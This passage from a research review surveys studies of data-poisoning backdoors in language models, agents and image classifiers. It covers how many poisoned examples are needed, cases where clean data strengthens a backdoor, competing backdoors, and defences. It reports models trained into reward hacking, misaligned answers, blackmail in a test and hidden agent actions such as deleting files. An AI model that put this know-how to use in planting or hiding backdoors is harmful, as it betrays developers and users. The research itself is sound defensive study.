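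*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters, but with a much higher threshold. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out a hidden malicious action alongside its normal work. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment, but it is good evidence that a large poison fraction cannot make up for too few poisoned examples.

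Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data but different random seeds ended with almost the same training loss, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a given number of poisoned examples is enough.

Pallakonda and colleagues did find that the ratio of poisoned to clean examples mattered. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the malicious behaviour on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. As in the attribution problem with the patched digits, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour, and the clean examples taught it to show the behaviour only when the trigger was present.

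### Counting examples or counting steps

Souly and colleagues conjecture that the number of poisoned examples matters because a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. They base this on experiments with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version at the halfway point, after 71,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and continued pretraining with poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German.

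The experiments varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and what share of the batch was poisoned. The spacing made little difference, since runs with a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step reached similar success rates once they had seen the same number of poisoned examples. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. One would expect this if the number of training steps with poisoned data matters as well as the number of poisoned examples, because a higher share per batch spreads the same examples over fewer steps.

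The linear model from the theory does not predict this. In that model, two poisoned examples in one batch push the trigger's weight about twice as far as one, so concentrating them in fewer batches should change almost nothing as long as the steps are small. A possible explanation, which Souly and colleagues did not test, is that common training methods rescale each step according to the recent size of the gradients, so a batch with five times as much poison does not move the weights five times as far.

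In a very large dataset, the number of poisoned examples is nearly the same as the number of training steps that include one, because a few hundred documents scattered at random through billions of tokens will almost always fall into different batches.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 training examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. In the linear model, the number would also have risen, but about sixteenfold. The number is therefore "near-constant" as clean data grows only if the training settings stay fixed.

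A result from Clarke and colleagues counts against the conjecture. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, using several batch sizes. Smaller batches spread the poisoned examples over more training steps, but the backdoor did not appear in any of the nine runs with batches of 64 or fewer. It appeared in four of the six runs with batches of 128 or 256, at rates between 2% and 30%, so a larger number of poisoned steps cannot explain why it appeared.

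### Poison at the beginning and at the end

Most of the results so far come from experiments that spread the poisoned examples evenly through training. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with all the poisoned examples and their matching refusals placed either before or after the harmless instructions, but spreading them evenly was the most effective way to implant the backdoor.

When the poisoned examples came at the beginning of training, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. (The figure caption equates this with 32,000 steps, but at the stated batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.) Poisoned examples at the end were very effective if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. They had little effect when the learning rate declined over the run,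 because the last weight updates were too small.

When 20 poisoned examples came at the beginning of the run, they created a backdoor that still partly worked after the clean fine-tuning. The same number created no backdoor when placed at the end, after the same clean fine-tuning. The clean examples could prevent the model from learning the backdoor but could not fully erase it once learned. When the run had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end to create a backdoor, which supports the idea that the earlier clean training caused the resistance.

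Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they suggest that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn, which they call path dependence. The same 20 examples can succeed or fail depending on what the model learned before them, so the number of examples needed is not a fixed property of the poison.

The pretraining experiments did not show this resistance. Three Pythia checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, each received ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. After four of these batches, every checkpoint had learned the language switch well. But four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, so the test could have missed a resistance that only works against smaller numbers.

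Backdoors planted in pretraining also faded more slowly. After the attack success rate had reached almost 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million text sequences. The success rate declined gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor seems more persistent depends on when one measures. Because they compared only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

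In a separate run, they trained the checkpoint from near the end of pretraining on five poisoned batches, then completed the original training schedule on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps. The clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

The pretrained backdoor survived training on far more clean examples than it took to remove the fine-tuned one. The two experiments used different models, behaviours, learning rates and types of clean data, so they cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

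If training on clean data weakens a backdoor, the number of poisoned documents needed must eventually rise as the amount of clean data grows. With 250 poisoned documents, the average gap between them was 48 million tokens of clean text in the 600-million-parameter run and about a billion in the 13-billion-parameter run. The larger model still learned the backdoor, so for this behaviour a billion clean tokens did not undo the effect of one poisoned document. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, far beyond what Souly and colleagues tested. If the backdoor fades logarithmically, the longer gaps would weaken it less than their length suggests, but this is an extrapolation from one run of about a thousand steps.

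### Other behaviours and other kinds of poison

Gibberish and a change of language are among the simplest behaviours to teach a model. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Evidence from 2026 supports that caution. In fine-tuning, 750 examples were too few to teach the hidden action. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 250 poisoned pretraining documents produced no successful attacks on command-line agents tested after post-training. Neither result contradicts the claim that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as clean data grows, but the figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour, and estimating the number for another behaviour requires a separate experiment.

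Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. As a small substitute, they fine-tuned models that had the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. These examples discouraged the backdoor behaviour but did not contain the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does could not choose such examples on purpose, although ordinary safety training might happen to include them if it already discourages the hidden behaviour.

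Even for one behaviour and one model, the number of poisoned examples does not by itself determine a backdoor's success rate. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% across three backdoor settings, depending only on which of the equally large sets of poisoned examples was used.

For some kinds of poison, success may depend on the fraction of examples that are poisoned rather than the count. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that gives a model a favourable or hostile sentiment toward a subject. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when the fraction stayed the same. The paper notes the contrast with Souly and colleagues.

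*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison that had no trigger and made models favour one of two competing entities in their answers. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually, with no sign of a threshold between failure and success. Because the fraction and the number of poisoned tokens rose together, it is unclear which of them drove the increase. Halder and colleagues also used poison without a trigger, and the general damage they measured grew with the poison fraction.

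The difference may depend on how often clean data trains against the poisoned behavior. Clean text seldom contains a rare trigger, but an opinion or a general loss of quality shows up on ordinary inputs, so more clean data means more training steps that directly oppose it. If this is right, the near-constant count is specific to backdoors with rare triggers, and the pattern should hold less well as the trigger becomes more common in clean text. None of these experiments varied how common the trigger was while holding everything else fixed.

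## Experiments in which clean data strengthens a backdoor

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported experiments in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger, even though clean text that rarely contains the trigger should leave it about as strong as before. Some of their poisoned datasets had almost no visible effect until they added clean examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that a remedy gains strength when diluted.

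### German from lists of numbers

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes acquires the trait too. In the original experiments, this required the teacher and the student to start from the same weights.

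Clarke and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher and instructed it to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The researchers discarded every output that was not a plain list, so the data contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them everyday questions, such as what their favourite colour was.

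After ten passes over the poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German on 72% of the prompts that contained the trigger name. The rate stayed at 0% on prompts with other names or no name.

Since the number of passes was fixed, adding clean lists also added training steps. To check whether the extra steps were responsible, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, and the student still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the student answered at most 4% of triggered prompts in German, and it used German about as often after unfamiliar names. Extra steps therefore can't explain the difference between the curve's two ends, but they could explain some of its shape, because the researchers did not repeat these checks for the intermediate mixtures.

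In another version, they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poison fraction. The rate was 0% both when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and it peaked at an average of 58.7% with 30% poison. A second set of runs on newly generated lists averaged only 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked with 35% poison, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the height of the peak.

### Old bird names and reward hacking

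The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were requests for a bird species, answered with now-obsolete names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these names gives it a 19th-century persona on unrelated topics, but has little effect on smaller open models. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 such examples marked with a trigger name, and it showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to triggered prompts. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the share rose to 71.9%.

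A language model scored these answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that it had counted as showing the persona, 55.5% contained a coherent persona. A stricter second rater found one in 27.5% of a smaller sample. Many of the remaining answers contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only after the trigger name. So clean data did strengthen the backdoor, but 71.9% is probably an overestimate of how often the model adopted a full persona.

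A third experiment used reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is marked. The poisoned examples included an inoculation prompt, an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Developers use such prompts hoping that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and not show it otherwise. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

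Here the dataset always had 970 examples, so each clean example replaced a poisoned one. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the student's answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned (for example, they encouraged something dangerous). With only 194 poisoned examples, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

Each run's reported rate comes from the most misaligned of its five checkpoints, which inflates all the rates a little. Students trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by this measure. The pure poison raised the rate about one percentage point above that baseline, and the mixture raised it about ten.

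### Whether the task or the trigger gets the credit

The digit classifier shows the effect of the clean data most clearly. Clarke and colleagues started with a network that already recognised digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 pictures of digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch.

The fine-tuned network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, even though the network saw each poisoned picture less often because the number of training steps stayed the same. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

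The network trained without clean 0s to 4s classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so what it had learned from the poison was not mainly about the patch. This is another case of the attribution problem, because the shapes alone could explain the wrong labels until clean digits of the same shapes were added. The network almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean data. The clean examples therefore created the backdoor only on kinds of digit that the attacker had never poisoned. On the poisoned kinds, the network already produced the label 7, and the clean examples made that depend on the patch.

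Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Suppose the trait has strength $\theta$ in the poisoned examples, and the student explains it as the sum of a contribution from the task, $b_{\text{task}}$, and one from the trigger, $b_{\text{trig}}$. In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list of numbers. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises

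$$n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ are the penalties on attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Both are measured in examples, so a penalty of 50 on a feature has the same effect as 50 extra examples that contain the feature but not the trait. The model assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because a network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name and needs only a small change in weight to attribute the trait to the task.

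In this expression, clean examples simply add to the penalty on the task. At the minimum, the two contributions are inversely proportional to their penalties, so $b_{\text{trig}}/b_{\text{task}}=(a+q\,n_c)/c$. The share of the trait attributed to the trigger, $L=b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, is then

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

The test questions can contain the trigger name but never the number task, so in the model, the student is assumed to show the trait more often as $L$ rises.

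Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the task gets 30 times as much credit as the trigger, and $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with $q=1$ gives the trigger about 67 times as much credit as the task, and $L$ rises to about 0.76. They chose the constants for illustration, so the formula accounts for the shape of the curve but does not predict the measured percentages.

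Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model of Pavlovian conditioning describes a similar effect in animals. If an animal already strongly associates a light with food, it learns little about a tone that always appears with the light before food. Showing the light without food weakens that association, so the animal can learn more about the tone when the two appear together before food again. Clean examples correspond to the light without food. Gradient starvation is a related effect in neural networks.

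Measurements inside two of the German students support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how the instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's internal state. This shift, of size 736, defined a "German direction", and they then measured how far fine-tuning had moved each student along it. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had moved by 100 on triggered prompts and by 51 on others, although it never answered in German at the end of training. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved by 600 on triggered prompts, while its movement on other prompts was almost at right angles to the German direction. The poison alone had therefore pushed the model slightly towards German with or without the trigger, and the clean data made the push large and specific to the trigger.

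### What the effect depends on

The trigger is essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some that had exceeded 90% with the names.

The clean data also has to resemble the poison to strengthen the backdoor. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matched clean examples, and to 6.0% when maths problems replaced them, which is no higher than with poison alone. In the German experiment, the model learned no backdoor when general instructions were the only clean data. Replacing half of the clean lists with instructions reduced the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers to the instructions came from. Unrelated data therefore does not reliably protect a model if the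 dataset also contains clean examples that resemble the poison.

Clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 gave an average German rate of 18% at the end of training and 1,500 gave 70%. In the formula, $L$ can never exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is. With the constants above, this ceiling only falls from 0.25 at 500 poisoned examples to 0.21 at 400, which does not by itself explain why the backdoor disappears.

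Training in batches may be part of the explanation. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest German rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, most batches contained no poisoned example. In the formula, which does not include batches, more clean data of the same kind always raises $L$.

It also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The language-model experiments normally used AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each step. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead, Gemma-3-4b-it, a second open-weight model, never learned to answer in German. In the bird experiment with Qwen3-8B, plain gradient descent produced a weak persona that appeared no more often after the trigger name than without it. The cause is uncertain, because these runs may have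 trained too little.

Two other results conflict with the formula. Under the formula, $L$ stays below about 0.03 without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are, yet Gemma learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them. The most effective poison fraction should also be $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is one half for perfectly matched clean data, but the peak in the bird experiment was between 2% and 15%. That would require a $q$ of at most about 0.03, meaning that the clean data was almost unrelated to the poison, when both consisted of requests for a bird species answered from the same book. Attribution seems to be the right general explanation, but this formula is a rough version of it.

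### When clean data weakens poison or makes no difference

Clarke and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work, including a 2025 study of subliminal learning by Schrodi and colleagues. In that study, the biased teacher's trait almost stopped transferring when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the data. When the poisoned examples have no trigger to distinguish them from the clean ones, the clean examples directly contradict them.

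Clarke and colleagues found the same contrast with a dataset of risky financial advice. Training on 1,500 examples without a trigger made 19% to 25% of Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions misaligned, and adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, the same mixture produced misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with the trigger and at most 5.4% of the time without it. This trigger was an instruction to be malicious, which may have helped, but a meaningless tag also worked with 6,000 poisoned examples.

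The financial advice was already effective without clean data, and the clean examples only confined the misalignment to triggered prompts, so this was not homeopathic learning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that misalignment can be confined in this way even if nobody has chosen a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. On average, the rate rose with the share of insecure code, although on some questions it peaked at an intermediate mixture.

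In pretraining, the amount of clean data made little difference, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model that Souly and colleagues tested. This may be compatible with homeopathic learning, because in the formula, adding clean data hardly changes $L$ once there is already plenty for contrast. With the constants above, going from 100,000 to two million clean examples only raises $L$ from 0.760 to 0.769. Pretraining sets contain so much text without the trigger that these models may already have been in this range. Neither group has tested this explanation.

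A study of preference training is harder to relate to these experiments. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who added a trigger word to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. They trained a reward model, which learns to score answers as the annotators would. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, its accuracy at preferring the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% on triggered prompts. But the language model trained on the reward model's scores learned the backdoor only when about 5% of the data was poisoned.

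Clarke and colleagues cite this as a case in which clean data weakens poison. However, the dataset size was fixed, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the fraction. Rando and Tramèr argue that the fraction matters more than the count, because two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. This is only weak evidence, because a second pass repeats the same examples. Their attacker also had less control, because in reinforcement learning the language model writes the answers itself and has to produce a harmful one before a corrupted score can reward it.

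The evidence for homeopathic learning itself is also narrow. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) write that clean examples "can sometimes" have this effect. They used two small language models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and datasets constructed for the purpose, and they did not test pretraining. They also did little to test whether strings that resemble the trigger set off the backdoor. When they tested this in the reward-hacking experiment, a similar prompt produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time.

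Nearly all the language-model runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to this method, so Clarke and colleagues also trained all of Gemma's weights. The German backdoor appeared in all nine of these runs, which is evidence against the adapter as the cause. It later disappeared in six of them, but in none of the nine comparable adapter runs. The two sets of runs used different learning rates, so it is unclear whether adapters make the backdoor last longer.

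### Judging a dataset by its parts

A developer who fine-tuned a test model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would see no German and might conclude that the lists were harmless. The same lists would then create a backdoor in a model trained on a larger dataset that included them. Clarke and colleagues conclude that one cannot always tell whether part of a training set is harmless without knowing the rest.

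Removing examples can be misleading too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to fine-tuning on answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different model's removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not, possibly because the new answers provided a contrast that deletion could not.

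This is a problem for data filters that evaluate examples one at a time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* illustrates it with a toy dataset of helpful answers in French, all written in capital letters. A developer who wants the French but not the capitals cannot separate them by deleting examples, because every example contains both.

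## Experiments that put several backdoors in one model

Clean data rarely counteracts a backdoor directly. A second backdoor competes with the first more closely, because it is also learned from rare examples, needs capacity in the same weights, and requires its own unusual output. It matters a great deal whether the model learns the two together or one after the other. When both are in the same training data, every pass through the data reinforces both, but when one is introduced later, the later training may do nothing to maintain the earlier one.

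### Backdoors planted together

Early evidence suggested that attackers interfere with each other. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) simulated independent attackers who all contributed pictures to one training set, each using a different trigger of randomly coloured pixels. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a lone attacker succeeded on 92.5% of triggered pictures. The average success rate fell to 45.4% with two attackers, 22.3% with five, 12.7% with ten and 9.3% with a hundred. Results on MNIST were similar.

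The attackers together always supplied 60% of the pictures and poisoned a fifth of those, so each attacker had fewer poisoned pictures as the group grew. But having fewer poisoned pictures cannot explain the whole decline. With ten attackers, each still poisoned about 1.2% of the data. A later study, *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), planted ten triggers in CIFAR-10 at once and used slightly less for each, 1% of the pictures, or 500. When all ten triggers had the same target class, their average success rate was 98.5%.

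Datta and colleagues gave every attacker a random scatter of pixels as a trigger, while Li, He and colleagues used ten distinct designs, from a single pixel to a slight warping of the whole picture. Similar triggers may be harder for a network to distinguish, although neither study tested this. The 2021 results also look unreliable. Four attackers with the same target averaged 13% in one CIFAR-10 experiment and 48% in another that seems to have used the same settings. With the total amount of poison held constant, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.6% with one attacker to 74.5% with a hundred, so the networks had got worse in general.

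Different targets do make coexistence harder. In the second of those four-attacker experiments, average success fell from 48% to 20% when each attacker chose a different target. In the study by Li, He and colleagues, it fell from 98.5% to 86.4% with random targets. Most of that loss came from two triggers, a small checkerboard, which dropped from 100% to 52%, and a modified version of it, which dropped from nearly 100% to 42%. The other eight stayed above 88%. This pattern would be expected if the network could not tell the two checkerboards apart and had to give both the same label.

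With only ten poisoned images per trigger, the triggers succeeded 33% of the time on average when they shared a target and 23% when their targets were random. Li, He and colleagues attribute this to differences in the triggers' strength, not to competition between them. One trigger, which varied from image to image, still succeeded 90% of the time with a shared target.

Language models can also hold several backdoors at once. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) planted three trigger phrases together, each in 3% of the training examples. Each phrase's success rate stayed within about two percentage points of its rate when planted alone. This comparison is a fairer test of interference than either image study made. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studied backdoors installed for useful purposes such as access control, found that several could mostly coexist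 with near-perfect activation, though their combined behaviour was "not strictly compositional".

### Backdoors planted one after another

Li, He and colleagues also planted their triggers in sequence, adding a new one every ten passes through the data. The single-pixel trigger started at 91.9%, fell to 41.0% after the next trigger and to 2.5% after the one following that. Almost all the triggers faded in this way. (The paper's equations leave the earlier poisoned pictures in the dataset when a new trigger arrives. If the experiment did too, the fading is puzzling, since the same triggers coexisted when planted together.)

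At least one of the faded backdoors, the checkerboard, recovered from a 45% success rate to 100% when the researchers planted a different trigger with a similar pattern of pixels.

Further training can weaken a backdoor even when it doesn't add another, so measuring the effect of a second backdoor requires a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Coward*. They gave a CIFAR-10 network a backdoor that made it classify warped pictures as class 1, then added a second one through further training that made it classify pictures with a pixel pattern as class 0. The first backdoor's success rate fell steadily, and clearly further than under ordinary fine-tuning. They call this the collision effect.

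An earlier detection method, BackdoorIndicator, relied on the opposite effect, in which a later backdoor with the same target helps to preserve an earlier one. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute both effects to how the network represents triggers. Triggers look unlike anything in clean data, so the network represents them in a shared region, away from ordinary pictures. A second backdoor with the same target strengthens the link between that region and the target class, while one with a different target links the region to a new class, so the earlier trigger then produces the new class too.

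The direct demonstration of collision used only one pair of backdoors. A detector that Li, Gu and colleagues built on collision provides further, indirect support. It is designed for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data. The server plants a harmless backdoor in the shared model and checks whether each participant's copy still has it. Against a simple attack on three image collections, the detector caught more than 95% of poisoned copies and wrongly flagged at most 10.5% of clean ones. The detector could not have achieved these results unless new backdoors regularly displaced the server's.

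### A second backdoor in a tool-using agent

If a new backdoor can displace an old one, a developer might be able to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The developer would install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the process also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposed earlier defences that use known backdoors to counter unknown ones.

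Huang, Puri and colleagues (August 2026) examined what happens to the original backdoor at each step in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carried out tasks with software tools such as email and file storage. The triggers were features of the user or the request, such as the user's location or language, and the hidden actions included deleting files and transferring money. When installed alone, most backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

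In every experiment, the original backdoor (A) and the defender's backdoor (B) had different triggers and actions, because a defender would not know A's. B's actions came from the same list of harmful actions as A's, although the paper describes B's response as benign. The experiments therefore tested one harmful backdoor against another, and a defender who skipped the unlearning step would have left a new harmful backdoor in the model.

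The training examples also taught the model to announce a trigger before acting on it, using one fixed phrase for each type of trigger, such as language triggers. These announcements let Huang and colleagues measure whether the model recognized a trigger separately from whether it took the harmful action. B failed to install in 15 of their 115 experiments. The other 100 ended as follows.

| Outcome for A after installing B | How often A's trigger still caused A's action | Experiments |
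|---|---|---|
| Erased | less than 5%, and the model seldom announced the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | at most 5%, but the model still announced the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial survival | between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | at least 50% | 15 |

These counts are also percentages because exactly 100 experiments remained. The paper's summary gives 56% as the rate for all 115 experiments, but a defender who tried the procedure once would have erased the original backdoor in only 49% of them.

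Despite the name, A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" cases. In several others, the model announced A's trigger and then performed neither harmful action. Conversely, Huang and colleagues found that for some of the 56 "erased" backdoors, the model no longer announced A's trigger but still responded to it with B's action. A defender who checked only for A's action would have counted these cases as successes.

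Under the collision rule, A should have faded in all 100 cases, because its action always differed from B's. It persisted in 15, so the rule is at best a tendency. The only clear pattern involved the type of trigger. When A and B had the same type, A never persisted. Rerouted triggers set off B's action at least half the time in 6 of 10 cases when the types matched, compared with 2 of 9 when they differed.

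Persistence also depended on how the attacker's examples were written. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived at rates of 54% to 77% and taught them again using examples generated by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing B erased four of them. Five cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a backdoor's initial success rate is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

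The study also does not compare B with an equal amount of training on clean examples, so some of the 56 erased backdoors might have disappeared under any further fine-tuning.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

In a backdoor of this kind, the trigger produces an internal signal that the trigger is present, and that signal produces the action. Later training can often reduce the loss by changing only the link from the signal to the action. If backdoors A and B share a signal, B's examples teach the model to follow that signal with B's action, but they don't stop A's trigger from producing the signal. A's trigger can then lead to B's action, which would explain why rerouting was strongest for triggers of the same type.

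Huang and colleagues also deliberately separated recognising a trigger from acting on it. In one version of the unlearning step, the model learned to announce B's trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the user's task. In the three models for which they report recognition, recognition stayed at 100% while the action disappeared. This is partly due to the design, because the researchers had already taught the model to announce triggers, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

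Independent evidence for the same division comes from models that make no announcement. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers that switch the output language. Some internal features detected a trigger well, but changing them had little effect on the model's behaviour. Changing other features controlled the language switch much better.

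To see what remained after unlearning, Huang and colleagues used the J-lens, which estimates the output words that each layer's activity favours. In a model with a working backdoor, trigger-related words dominated the later layers. After the defence, words from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten most favoured in intermediate layers.

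These traces show that the defence did not return the model's internal activity to what it would have been without the backdoor. The researchers did not try to revive A, so the traces do not show that it could return. They may not even show that the model still recognised the trigger. In the backdoored model, trigger-related words were also prominent on an input without the trigger, until the final layer switched to the normal answer, so the traces could partly reflect training on the general subject of triggers. The published picture also covers only one sequence of backdoors, and the researchers calibrated the lens on examples from the backdoor training and the defence, which may have made trigger-related words easier to find.

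A small comparison of weights suggests that one backdoor can displace another without rewriting the same weights. For eight pairs of backdoors, A and B, Huang and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights that changed most when they installed A and the 1,000 that changed most when they added B. No pair had more than four weights on both lists. The neurons whose activity changed most overlapped far more, usually by about half or more. They call these measurements preliminary, and the overlap did not clearly distinguish backdoors that were erased from those that persisted.

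### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

After installing B, Huang and colleagues trained the model to behave normally when B's trigger appeared. A's success rate was below 5% after 35 of 40 such runs. In most of these, A had not persisted through B's installation, so the runs are a weak test of whether the training removes A when it does persist. A's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs that taught the model just to do the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 that taught it to announce the trigger and decline.

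An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues installed two, three or four together and then added an unrelated B. This erased the originals in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% for backdoors installed alone. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly active. The researchers suggest that backdoors installed together reinforce each other. However, the 78 cases are not independent, because they came from a small number of models.

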